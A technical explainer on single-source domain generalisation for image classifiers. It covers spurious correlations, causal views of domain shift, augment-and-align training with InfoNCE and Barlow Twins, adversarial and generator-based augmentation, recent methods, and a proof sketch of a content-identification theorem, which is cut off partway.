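# Learning invariant representations for generalisation from a single training domain

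## Training on one domain and testing on others

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data of one or a few kinds so that it also works on kinds absent from the training set. In the standard example, from image classification, a network learns to name the objects in photographs and then has to name the same objects in pencil sketches. Networks often fail at this switch, which people make without noticing. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, trace the problem to 2011, when Blanchard and co-workers tried to automate the sorting of cells in blood samples. Classifiers trained on past patients' samples did not generalise to new patients, whose data nobody could collect in advance. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in one standard image collection (Caltech101) and tested it on another (LabelMe).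 Accuracy was 99.6% on Caltech101 and 11.8% on LabelMe.

A *domain* is usually defined as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over images $X$ and labels $Y$. Photographs of seven object classes form one domain, and sketches of the same seven classes form another. Because the distribution is joint, two domains can differ in how the images look, in how common each class is, or in which label goes with which image. A *source domain* supplies the training data, and a *target domain* appears only at test time. In *single-source domain generalisation*, the learner gets one labelled source domain and has to do well on several unseen targets. It may not use target data for any purpose, including alignment, calibration and adaptation (*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, 2026).

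Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *PEER pressure*, write the network as $F = C \circ H$. The *feature extractor* $H$ turns an image into a vector of numbers, the image's *representation*, and the *classifier* $C$ turns that vector into a label. Plain training adjusts both parts to make the average classification error on the source data as small as possible:

$$\min_{H,C}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(C(H(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

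Here $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. This training method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Cho and Lee, in *Learning to ignore* (2023), report that a network with plain training on photographs classifies 42.02% of sketches correctly. Random guessing among seven classes would get about 14%, so some of what the network learns from photographs carries over to sketches, though much of it does not.

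Most methods for training on a single domain start with *augmentation*, which changes a training image in a way that is meant to preserve its label. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) lists random crops, flips, blurring, colour distortion and cutting out patches as common image augmentations. The designer uses knowledge of the task to choose the augmentations and a distribution over their settings, such as the position and size of a crop. For example, a horizontal flip doesn't change whether an image shows a dog, but it would make the labels wrong in a dataset where they were "left" and "right".

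### Why a predictive feature can fail elsewhere

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the failure with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore reach a low training error by labelling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. Ordinary training doesn't penalise this, because it only minimises average error, and background colour predicts the label in the source domain, perhaps more reliably than the outline of an animal that is distant or half hidden. The problem appears only when somebody tests the network on an image such as a cow on a sandy beach. Statisticians call such a link *spurious*, meaning that nobody should expect it to hold in new data as it did in the old.

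The same problem occurs with real photographs of cows on beaches. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs. It tagged an animal on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture of cows, its top five tags included no animal, and for another, its most specific animal tag was "mammal".

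Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same researchers also measured the effect on images from camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those ten and on images from nine others. With 15 animal classes and no empty frames, the error was 19.06% at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations rose from about 2.2 to 2.4 times the error at familiar ones. Class frequencies probably do not explain the gap, because the overall mix of species was similar in both groups of locations. The gap also remained despite ordinary augmentation during training, which included random crops, horizontal flips and colour distortion.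 *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for 31 classes of UK wildlife, warns that such models still tend to learn features of the cameras as well as the animals.

### What a second training domain reveals

Suppose the learner gets cow pictures from two countries and knows which country each picture comes from. In the first country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second 90% do (the figures are again from Arjovsky and colleagues). Pasture predicts "cow" well in both countries, but the strength of the link differs between them, which is a reason to distrust it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with a much larger contrast, between Ireland, where most cow pictures have a grassy background, and India, where many more cows stand in city streets.

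Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example of the comparison. Let $X_1$ be random with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$, the quantity to predict, be $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. We fit the best linear prediction of $Y$ separately in two domains, one with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other with $\sigma^2 = 20$.

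| Inputs used | Best weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Best weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

A model trained on only the first dataset gets the lowest error by putting nine tenths of the weight on $X_2$, and nothing in that dataset shows that this is a mistake. The second dataset shows the problem, because only the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone keeps the same weight across both. In a third domain, where an outside intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, that predictor still works, while the other two, which use $X_2$, make wildly wrong predictions. Merging the two datasets discards this evidence. Ordinary training on the merged data again relies on $X_2$, because the average error does not depend on which dataset each example came from.

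With one source domain, the learner has no second domain to compare it with. Splitting the photographs at random into two halves does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting them by another variable produces halves that differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can create new spurious links and destroy the stable one. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) offers a partial objection. If each image counts as its own domain, one dataset is enough to show that grass is not "cow", since a fifth of the cows in the 80% dataset stand somewhere else. This test is far stricter, and the same paper acknowledges that a few pictures labelled "cow" with no cow in them may lead the learner to discard the features of cows as well. The test also could not rule out a background that appeared with every cow in the source data.

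More examples from one domain are a poor substitute for more domains. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a bound, due to Blanchard and co-workers, for the case where source and target domains are drawn at random from one population of domains. The bound limits how far the average error on $M$ source domains, with $n$ examples each, can differ from the average error over the whole population. Two of its three terms shrink only as $M$ grows, so at $M = 1$ they stay the same however large $n$ becomes. An upper bound cannot prove that one domain is too few, but this one suggests that the shortage is of domains rather than examples.

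Training on several domains does not guarantee generalisation either. The camera-trap classifier was trained on ten locations, though standard training pooled their data. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a relation that is stable across the training domains is stable across all domains, provided the training domains are sufficiently diverse and there are enough of them. The number required grows with the size of the representation. Two domains were often enough in their experiments, but they had no comparable proof for nonlinear networks.

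*Domain adaptation* is a neighbouring problem with a more generous supply of data: the learner also gets examples from the target domain, usually without labels. A classical bound shows what those examples buy. For a classifier $h$ with error $\epsilon_S$ on the source and $\epsilon_T$ on the target,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term $d(S,T)$ measures how much the two sets of images differ in ways the family of classifiers can detect, and $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any one classifier in the family achieves on both domains. Wang and colleagues explain that unlabelled images from both domains suffice to estimate $d$, so an adaptation method can search for a representation that makes it small. Domain generalisation provides no target images, so nobody can compute $d$ before deployment.

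### Domain shift in causal terms

The literature uses causal models to describe how data like the cow pictures arise. A *latent variable* is one that affects the data without appearing in it. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use the example of the country where a picture was taken. A picture taken in Switzerland is more likely to show a cow than a camel, and more likely to show a pasture than a desert. Country is therefore also a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things (here animal and landscape) correlate although neither causes the other.

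A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, arrows run from country to animal and landscape, and from animal and landscape to the image. A rule determines the value of each variable. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write this rule as $X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the variables with arrows into $X_i$ and $U_i$ is random noise.

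An *intervention* changes one of these rules from outside and leaves the others unchanged. A *hard intervention* fixes a variable at a constant, as if somebody moved every animal onto sand before photographing it. Country then no longer influences landscape, and landscape no longer predicts the animal. A *soft intervention* changes the rule without fixing the variable's value. For example, photographers might still find most cows on pasture but start looking for some in other places.

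A *counterfactual* describes how an existing picture would have looked had something in it been different, for example if the cow in a photograph had stood on sand, in the same pose and light. Finding it means keeping the noise at the values it had when the picture was taken and changing only the rule for the landscape. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that keeping these noise values distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary intervention.

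A change of domain changes one or more of the rules that generate the data, and Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that a small shift usually affects only a few of them. For example, going from Ireland to India changes where cows stand but not their shape. Augmentation simulates such a change without requiring new images. Ilse and colleagues treat random colour changes as a simulated intervention on colour, and von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret each altered image as a counterfactual under a soft intervention on the properties that the augmentation can change.

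However, augmentations can fail to imitate the change of domain. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications one usually cannot check whether the augmentations alter every feature that the change will affect. The augmentations may also damage features tied to the label.

### Two kinds of invariance

A representation is *augmentation-invariant* if the augmentations used in training leave it unchanged. In symbols,

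$$H(x) = H(\bar{x})$$

for every source image $x$ and every altered copy $\bar{x}$ that the augmentations can produce. Labels and target domains do not occur in this condition, and anyone with the source images can test it.

A representation is *domain-invariant* if it keeps the same relation to the label in the source domain $S$ and in every target domain of interest $T_1, \dots, T_K$:

$$P_S\big(Y \mid H(X)=h\big) = P_{T_k}\big(Y \mid H(X)=h\big) \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

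for every value $h$ that occurs in both domains. This follows the idea of Arjovsky and colleagues, who ask that one and the same classifier on top of the representation be the best possible in all domains at once. Testing it takes labelled data from the targets, which is exactly what the single-source learner lacks.

Some work uses "domain-invariant" to mean something different, that the representation has the same distribution in every domain. If cows make up half the animals in one domain and a tenth in another, a perfect cow detector will fire at different rates in the two, and forcing the rates to match would make it less accurate. The condition above requires only that, when the detector fires, the animal is a cow equally often in both domains.

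A feature can be invariant to augmentations without being invariant across domains, and vice versa. Suppose the only augmentation is a colour shift. The shift preserves the texture of grass, so a grass detector can be perfectly augmentation-invariant and still fail on beach images. The typical coat colour of a breed may stay the same from farm to farm, but the colour shift would teach the network to ignore it. A feature extractor that maps every image to the same vector is augmentation-invariant but useless, so methods combine an invariance requirement with the ordinary classification loss.

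Many single-source methods add a loss term that pulls $H(x)$ and $H(\bar{x})$ together, hoping to obtain domain-invariant features. Cho and colleagues point out that this alignment guarantees only augmentation-invariant features. According to Cho and Lee, whether augmentation invariance leads to domain invariance depends on how closely the augmentations resemble the real shift between source and target. They think a close match is feasible for a small shift, such as the one between two collections of handwritten digits, but hard to achieve for the shift from photographs to sketches.

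## How augment-and-align training works

*Augment-and-align* training, as Cho and Lee call it, adds one term to plain training. A function $G$ turns each source image $x$ into an altered copy $\bar{x} = G(x)$, and training minimises a classification loss plus an alignment loss. In the notation of Cho and colleagues, with an explicit weight $w$ on the second term, the objective is

$$\min_{H,C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(C(H(x)),y\big) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{align}\big(H(x),H(\bar{x})\big)\Big]$$

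The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5. The alignment loss falls as the representations of an image and its copy become more alike.

Training processes the source images in batches of, say, 32 photographs. $G$ makes an altered copy of each photograph, and the feature extractor $H$ turns all 64 pictures into vectors. The classifier $C$ predicts a label for each original, and the cross-entropy loss compares these predictions with the true labels. Many methods, including Cho and Lee's, also compare predictions for the copies with the labels of their originals. The alignment loss compares the vectors of the originals with those of the copies, usually without using labels. The computer then calculates how a small change in each weight of $H$ and $C$ would affect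 the total loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. $G$ makes new copies for the next batch.

A small network called the *projection head* often sits between $H$ and the alignment loss, so the loss compares projected vectors. This loosens the requirement because two projected vectors can match while their representations still differ, so $H$ may keep some information about the alteration.

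If the alignment loss is the squared distance between $H(x)$ and $H(\bar{x})$, only the classification loss prevents *collapse*, in which the network maps every image to the same vector. The classification loss still allows a milder collapse, in which all images of a class share one vector and all other information about them is lost. Cho and colleagues discuss two alignment losses, InfoNCE and Barlow Twins, which come from self-supervised learning. Self-supervised learning trains networks without labels, so there was no classification loss and these losses had to prevent collapse on their own.

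### InfoNCE

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE for predicting later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier parts. For a batch of $N$ images, with $z_i$ the vector of the $i$-th image and $\bar{z}_i$ that of its copy, a common form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{InfoNCE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,\bar{z}_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(z_i,\bar{z}_j)/\tau\big)}$$

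Here $s$ measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive constant, and a small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the right copy of image $i$, called the *positive*, out of all $N$ copies in the batch. The other $N-1$ copies are the *negatives*.

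The negatives prevent collapse. If all vectors are the same, all similarities are equal, the fraction is $1/N$, and the loss is $\log N$, the same as for random guessing. For 32 images, that is 3.47. If instead each image has similarity 1 to its own copy and 0 to the rest, the loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is about 0.001. However, the negatives can include images of the same class. Among 32 photographs from seven classes, at least one class has five or more, and the loss pushes those apart like any others.

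InfoNCE has a second interpretation, in terms of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. van den Oord and colleagues derive the bound

$$I(z;\bar{z}) \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}_{InfoNCE}$$

so a lower loss guarantees more shared information between image and copy. At collapse the bound is zero. It can never exceed $\log N$, which is one reason why the method favours large batches.

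Much of the single-source literature justifies alignment in terms of mutual information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified version estimates it accurately, but produced representations that were no better for downstream tasks. They conclude that contrastive training benefits from learning how much more likely one view becomes when the other is known, and does not need an accurate estimate of mutual information. InfoNCE may still work as an alignment loss, but its connection to mutual information is a weak explanation of why.

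### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevent collapse without negatives. Their loss compares the components of the vectors across a whole batch. After subtracting the batch average from each component, it computes a *cross-correlation matrix*

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z_{b,i}\,\bar{z}_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b z_{b,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b \bar{z}_{b,j}^2}}$$

where $b$ runs over the images, and $i$ and $j$ over the components. $M_{ij}$ lies between −1 and 1 and tells how closely component $i$ of the originals varies with component $j$ of the copies. The loss is

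$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = \sum_{k} (1-M_{kk})^2 + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j} M_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is zero when each component varies over the copies exactly as it does over the originals. The second sum, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, is zero when different components are uncorrelated.

Suppose the vectors have two components, and $M$ has 0.9 and 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 in both other places. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the value that Zbontar and colleagues found best, the loss is

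$$(1-0.9)^2 + (1-0.8)^2 + 0.005\,(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0004 = 0.0504$$

A component that takes the same value for every image has no variation to correlate, so it cannot bring its diagonal entry to 1. This rules out full collapse. The second sum penalises a subtler failure, in which every component carries the same information. In two dimensions the penalty is weak, because two identical, perfectly invariant components fill the matrix with ones and give a loss of only 0.01, less than in the example. The penalty grows with the number of outputs. Zbontar and colleagues used 8,192, which makes about 67 million off-diagonal entries, so copying one component into every output would add about 335,500 to the loss.

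Both terms were necessary in the Barlow Twins experiments, which trained networks without labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then fitted a simple classifier to the frozen representations. The full loss gave an accuracy of 71.4%. The first term alone gave 57.3%, and the second alone gave 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Barlow Twins also lost almost no accuracy at a batch size of 256, where SimCLR, a method based on InfoNCE, lost about four percentage points. Cho and colleagues prefer Barlow Twins for this reason, since benchmarks for single-source generalisation are often small.

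Neither loss refers to a target domain. The alignment term uses source images and their augmented copies, and the cross-entropy also uses source labels. With the same $G$, training a classifier for sketches would minimise the same function as training one for night-time photographs. Any information about an unseen domain must therefore come from $G$ or from design choices made before training. Zbontar and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed some types of augmentation. They suggest that this sensitivity to $G$ is useful because the choice of distortions controls what the representation ignores.

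### Random transformations

The easiest way to build $G$ is to pick ordinary image operations at random. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) starts from a list of 14, including rotation, shearing, shifting, changes of colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness, and an "identity" operation that does nothing. For each image, it picks $N$ operations, each with probability 1/14, and applies them in sequence at a common strength $M$ ($N$ and $M$ here are the paper's symbols, not the batch size and matrix above). With $N = 2$ there are 196 possible sequences.

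RandAugment does not learn anything about the images. A user tries a few values of $N$ and $M$ and keeps the pair that does best on held-out data, which in single-source generalisation must come from the source domain. Earlier methods chose from $10^{32}$ or more augmentation policies, while RandAugment chooses from about $10^2$. Cubuk and colleagues found that RandAugment matched or beat the accuracy of those methods on several standard datasets.

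Labels stay valid only because somebody chose harmless operations and a moderate strength; nothing checks that the altered images still match their labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best strength rose with the size of the network and, more surprisingly, with the number of training images. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that heavy distortion may obscure the signal when there are few training images. All these measurements used test images of the same kind as the training images, so the best strength for an unseen domain could be quite different.

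The augmentation operations can imitate another camera, other lighting or a tilted view, but they cannot move a cow from pasture to sand, show its other side, or turn it into a pencil sketch. Applying more of them in sequence widens the range of images but still produces none of these changes.

### Adversarial perturbation

A random procedure spends much of its effort on copies that the network already classifies correctly. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, compute alterations that the current network finds hard. They start from a worst-case problem:

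$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $P_0$ for the source domain, and $P$ for any domain within distance $\rho$ of it. The network should do as well as possible on the worst such domain. The distance $D$ is a *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving examples around. Moving an example with features $z$ and label $y$ to features $z'$ and label $y'$ costs

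$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z-z'\rVert^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

so changing a label is infinitely expensive. The features come from the last hidden layer of the network itself. This allows large changes in the pixels, such as added colour, provided the network represents the two images similarly.

Nobody can search over all distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a penalty of weight $\gamma$ and alternate between two phases. In their experiments on digits, the network first trained for 100 steps. The procedure then took source images and changed the pixels of each in 15 steps, each time in the direction that most increased

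$$\ell(\theta;(x,y)) - \gamma\,c$$

The method added each altered image to the training set under its original label and could then repeat the cycle. The network trained on old and new images together, using the ordinary classification loss. The feature distance limits how the images are altered but is not part of that loss, so this is augmentation without an alignment term, although a designer could add one.

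For large $\gamma$ and under smoothness assumptions, an altered image's features lie at about $z + \frac{1}{\gamma}\nabla_z\ell$, a short step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This step tends to weaken whatever evidence the network relies on. That helps if the network recognises cows by green pasture, but if it relies on the animal itself, the step weakens that evidence too. The infinite cost of changing a label does not prevent this, because the procedure copies the old label. Whether a person would still see a cow in the new image depends on how large $\gamma$ is and how good the features are.

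Focusing on the worst case can also reduce accuracy on a target that resembles the source. When Volpi and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their procedure lowered accuracy on USPS, a similar set. They attribute the drop to the procedure not exploring domains so close to the source. They also cannot tune $\gamma$ properly, because the distance to a future target is unknown. They therefore train several networks with different values of $\gamma$ and, for each test image, use the network that gives its top class the highest score.

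Qiao, Zhao and Peng introduced M-ADA in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) to generate training domains further from the source. It creates several altered domains using a task loss that makes images hard for the network, a consistency loss that keeps their features close to those of the originals, and a relaxation loss that allows larger changes. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), a later paper that uses the same scheme, explains that the relaxation loss is necessary because the consistency loss alone keeps the altered images too close to the originals. The relaxation loss relies on a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With this loss, M-ADA can produce larger shifts than Volpi and colleagues' method, but larger shifts are also more likely to damage the object, and the distance is still measured in the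 network's own features.

### Trained image generators

A third approach trains a separate network to produce the copies. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, L2D. Its "style-complement module" sends an image through several parallel transformations and takes a weighted sum of the results. Each transformation has a convolutional layer, a layer that changes the style through learnable shifts of mean and variance, and a transposed convolutional layer that turns the result back into an image. The module is trained to *minimise* the mutual information between the features of the source and generated images. According to *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023), training alternates between the stylising module and the classification network.

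PDEN, from *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) by Li, Gao and colleagues, generates new domains one after another. Its generators simulate photometric changes, such as lighting and colour, and geometric ones, such as shape and position. For classification, PDEN uses contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes InfoNCE, to learn a representation in which each class forms a tight cluster. According to the paper, earlier methods lacked constraints to keep the generated images safe and useful.

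Cho and Lee spell out what such constraints can look like. Their generator passes an image through an encoder, a style-transfer module and a decoder, and they adopt safeguards from L2D and PDEN. Its training loss has up to four parts:

- a classification loss on the copy, which is high if the current network no longer gives it the original label;
- a cycle loss $\lVert x - G_{cyc}(\bar{x})\rVert$, which is high if a second network cannot recover the original from the copy;
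- a diversity loss $-\lVert\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2\rVert$, which falls as two copies of the same image become more different;
- an adversarial loss, which is the Barlow Twins loss with its sign reversed.

The last part trains the generator and the feature extractor $H$ against each other. The generator learns to make copies whose features do not match the originals, and $H$ learns to remove the mismatch. Cho and Lee train a series of generators this way. When they train a new one, they also load two earlier ones at random and align all pairs among the original and the three generators' copies, so that features must stay consistent across several different alterations.

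The first two safeguards do not guarantee that the object stays recognisable. The label check uses the same network that is being trained, so if that network recognises cows by pasture, it will still label a copy "cow" when the pasture is intact but the cow is ruined. The cycle loss requires the copy to keep information about the original that a second network can recover, but that information need not be visible to a person or useful for naming the object.

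A trained generator can produce colours, textures and combinations of style that nobody specified in advance, but it still works by transforming source images. It can repaint a photograph of a horse in flat colours, but a sketch artist also leaves out most lines and exaggerates others, and the training data contains no examples of this. A loss that rewards difference from the source does not favour differences that resemble sketches over any others.

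### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods keep the adversarial search but restrict it to recognisable operations. *AdvST* (2023), by Zheng, Huai and Zhang, made the settings of standard augmentations learnable and gave infinite cost to alterations that change the label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, use an objective of the same type:

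$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;\tau(x;\omega),y) - \lambda\,d_\theta(\tau(x;\omega),x)\big] + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The search adjusts $\omega$, the settings of the transformations $\tau$, instead of individual pixels. The feature distance $d_\theta$ again limits how much a copy can differ from its original, and the last term keeps the weights small.

What is new in their method is the learning rate, the size of each training step. A *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast a small disturbance to a system grows or shrinks, in this case a disturbance $\delta\theta$ to the network's weights:

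$$LE = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert\delta\theta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta\theta_0\rVert}$$

If the exponent is positive, disturbances grow and training is unstable, while a strongly negative exponent means they die out quickly. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, known as the edge of chaos. For a single weight with curvature $h$, one step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small disturbance by $1-\eta h$. With $h = 2$, a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.8 and an exponent of −0.22, and halving the step size gives 0.9 and −0.11. Their rule multiplies the learning rate by $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta LE)$ whenever the exponent has risen by $\Delta LE$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the learning rate can fall but never rise.

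The exponent controls how the network learns from the altered images; it does not choose them, despite the paper's title. The method assumes that the adjustable transformations cover the relevant changes in unseen domains, and that weights found near the edge of chaos yield features that carry over to those domains. The second assumption is a conjecture about training dynamics, since the exponent is calculated without data from the target domain.

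*Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (Yan, Heidari and Guo, 2025) alters features rather than images. The method stores a bank of feature vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from training. For a new image with features $z$, the network computes positive similarity weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and forms the mixture $z^a = \sum_i\alpha_i z_i$. The classifier receives $z$ and $z^a$ side by side. During training, the target label mixes the image's own label with the labels of the stored vectors, weighted by the same $\alpha_i$.

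Yan and colleagues first fill the bank by clustering the training features and sampling from each cluster. They later replace part of the bank, for example 70%, with adversarial features, made by moving training features in the direction of higher loss and adding random noise. At test time, features from an unseen domain pass through the same mixing step, so $z^a$ always lies among the stored vectors, and source and target features share a common region without an alignment loss. The method assumes that a sketch of a dog will be most similar to the stored dogs. If its nearest neighbours are horses, the mixture lies in the right region but suggests the wrong class, so domain invariance in the sense of this report fails.

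The BiSDG method in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* departs furthest from alignment. It builds five *surrogate domains*, each by applying a fixed group of three operations to every source image. One group changes hue, contrast and bright pixels, and another rotates, shifts and shears. A "prompt encoder" takes a batch of images from one domain and outputs two vectors, which rescale and shift the features of that batch. This lets the classification network adjust to a domain instead of discarding all information about it.

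Training has two levels. The inner level updates the feature extractor and classifier on source images, using a cross-entropy loss and a term that penalises changes in predictions under small worst-case perturbations. The outer level updates the prompt encoder so that the resulting network classifies the surrogate domains well. An exact solution would require retraining the network for every candidate encoder, so BiSDG approximates this with a single inner gradient step.

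According to the same paper, earlier methods do well on targets that resemble the augmented source data and poorly on the rest. BiSDG only partly solves this problem. Its encoder learns to adjust features from five hand-made domains, all derived from the source images, and the method relies on the adjustment also working for a domain that resembles none of the five.

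## Proof of what alignment recovers

The alignment loss contains no information about unseen domains, so the augmentations determine what it extracts from the source images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of an idealised model of images, a perfectly trained network keeps everything the augmentations leave unchanged and discards everything they can change.

### Content and style

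In their model, a list of numbers $z$ determines each image through a fixed function $f$. For a photograph of a cow, these latent factors might include the shape of the animal, its coat colour, the texture of the ground and the direction of the light. An augmentation changes some of the factors, and the same $f$ then produces the altered copy:

$$z=(c,s),\qquad x=f(c,s),\qquad \bar{x}=f(c,\bar{s})$$

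The *content* $c$ consists of the factors that no augmentation changes, and the *style* $s$ consists of those that augmentations may change. For each copy, a random subset of the style factors gets new random values, which may depend on the old ones, and the rest stay the same. This matches practice, where a colour distortion changes an object's hue but not its position.

The factors may depend on one another. For example, breed (content) may influence coat colour (style), but style must not influence content, because then a change of style would change the content too. Most earlier theorems of this kind assumed that all latent factors were statistically independent. That assumption would rule out the problem here, in which cows and pasture tend to occur together.

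A representation *block-identifies* the content if

$$H(x)=\varphi(c)$$

for some invertible function $\varphi$. Anyone who knew $\varphi$ could then calculate every content factor from the representation, and changing the style would not affect it.

Alignment recovers the factors as a block, within which the individual factors may stay mixed. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives an example in which one encoder learns the horizontal and vertical position of a shape and another learns their sum and difference. Both encoders hold the same information, since a sum of 4 and a difference of 2 imply positions 3 and 1. Similarly, a network may spread the shape of the cow and the texture of the grass over all its outputs, so deleting any one output would not remove the grass.

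Style can still be predictable from a block-identified representation. If most animals of a breed are brown, a representation that contains only the breed is enough to guess the coat colour well.

### The theorem

The result closest to practice is their Theorem 4.4. It concerns a feature extractor with $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content factors, and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(H)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H(x)-H(\bar{x})\rVert^2-\mathrm{Ent}\big(H(x)\big)$$

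The first term is the alignment loss. $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the *differential entropy*, which measures how widely the outputs spread. For outputs between 0 and 1, it is 0 if they are uniformly distributed, negative otherwise, and falls to minus infinity if they collapse to a point.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so different latent factors always give different images.
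- The probability density of $z$ is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in a small region around the old one.
- The designer knows $n_c$ and gives the network that many outputs.

Then every smooth $H$ that minimises the loss block-identifies the content.

A toy case shows how the two terms work together. Suppose there is one content factor $c$ and one style factor $s$, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the augmentation draws a new $s$ at random.

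| Output of $H$ | Alignment term | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| $c/2$ | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| $s$ | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1-c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alignment rules out the style factor, and entropy rules out collapse. The last two rows tie because $1-c$ holds the same information as $c$, which is the ambiguity that $\varphi$ allows.

### The proof

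The proof begins by constructing a feature extractor that achieves the lowest possible loss. The extractor recovers $c$ from the image by inverting $f$, then replaces each content factor with its percentile, given the factors before it in the list. For example, if the first factor is body length and a cow's body is longer than 80% of bodies, the first output is 0.8. The second output might be the percentile of the cow's leg length among animals with that body length. Percentiles are uniformly distributed, and conditioning on the earlier factors makes them independent, so the outputs fill the range evenly and their entropy is 0. The altered copy has the same content, so the alignment term is also 0.

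The alignment term cannot be negative and the entropy cannot be positive, so the loss cannot be below 0. Any other minimiser must therefore also make both terms 0. It must give an image and its copy the same vector (with probability one), and its outputs must be uniformly distributed. Because both terms can be 0 at once, giving alignment a different positive weight would not change the set of minimisers.

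The next step is to show that such a minimiser cannot depend on style. Let $r(c,s)=H(f(c,s))$ be the representation as a function of the latent factors. If $r$ changes with a style factor $s_l$ at some point, then, because $r$ is smooth, some output strictly rises or falls with $s_l$ over a short interval around that point. Two images with $s_l$ slightly above and slightly below the point, and all other factors the same, therefore have different representations.

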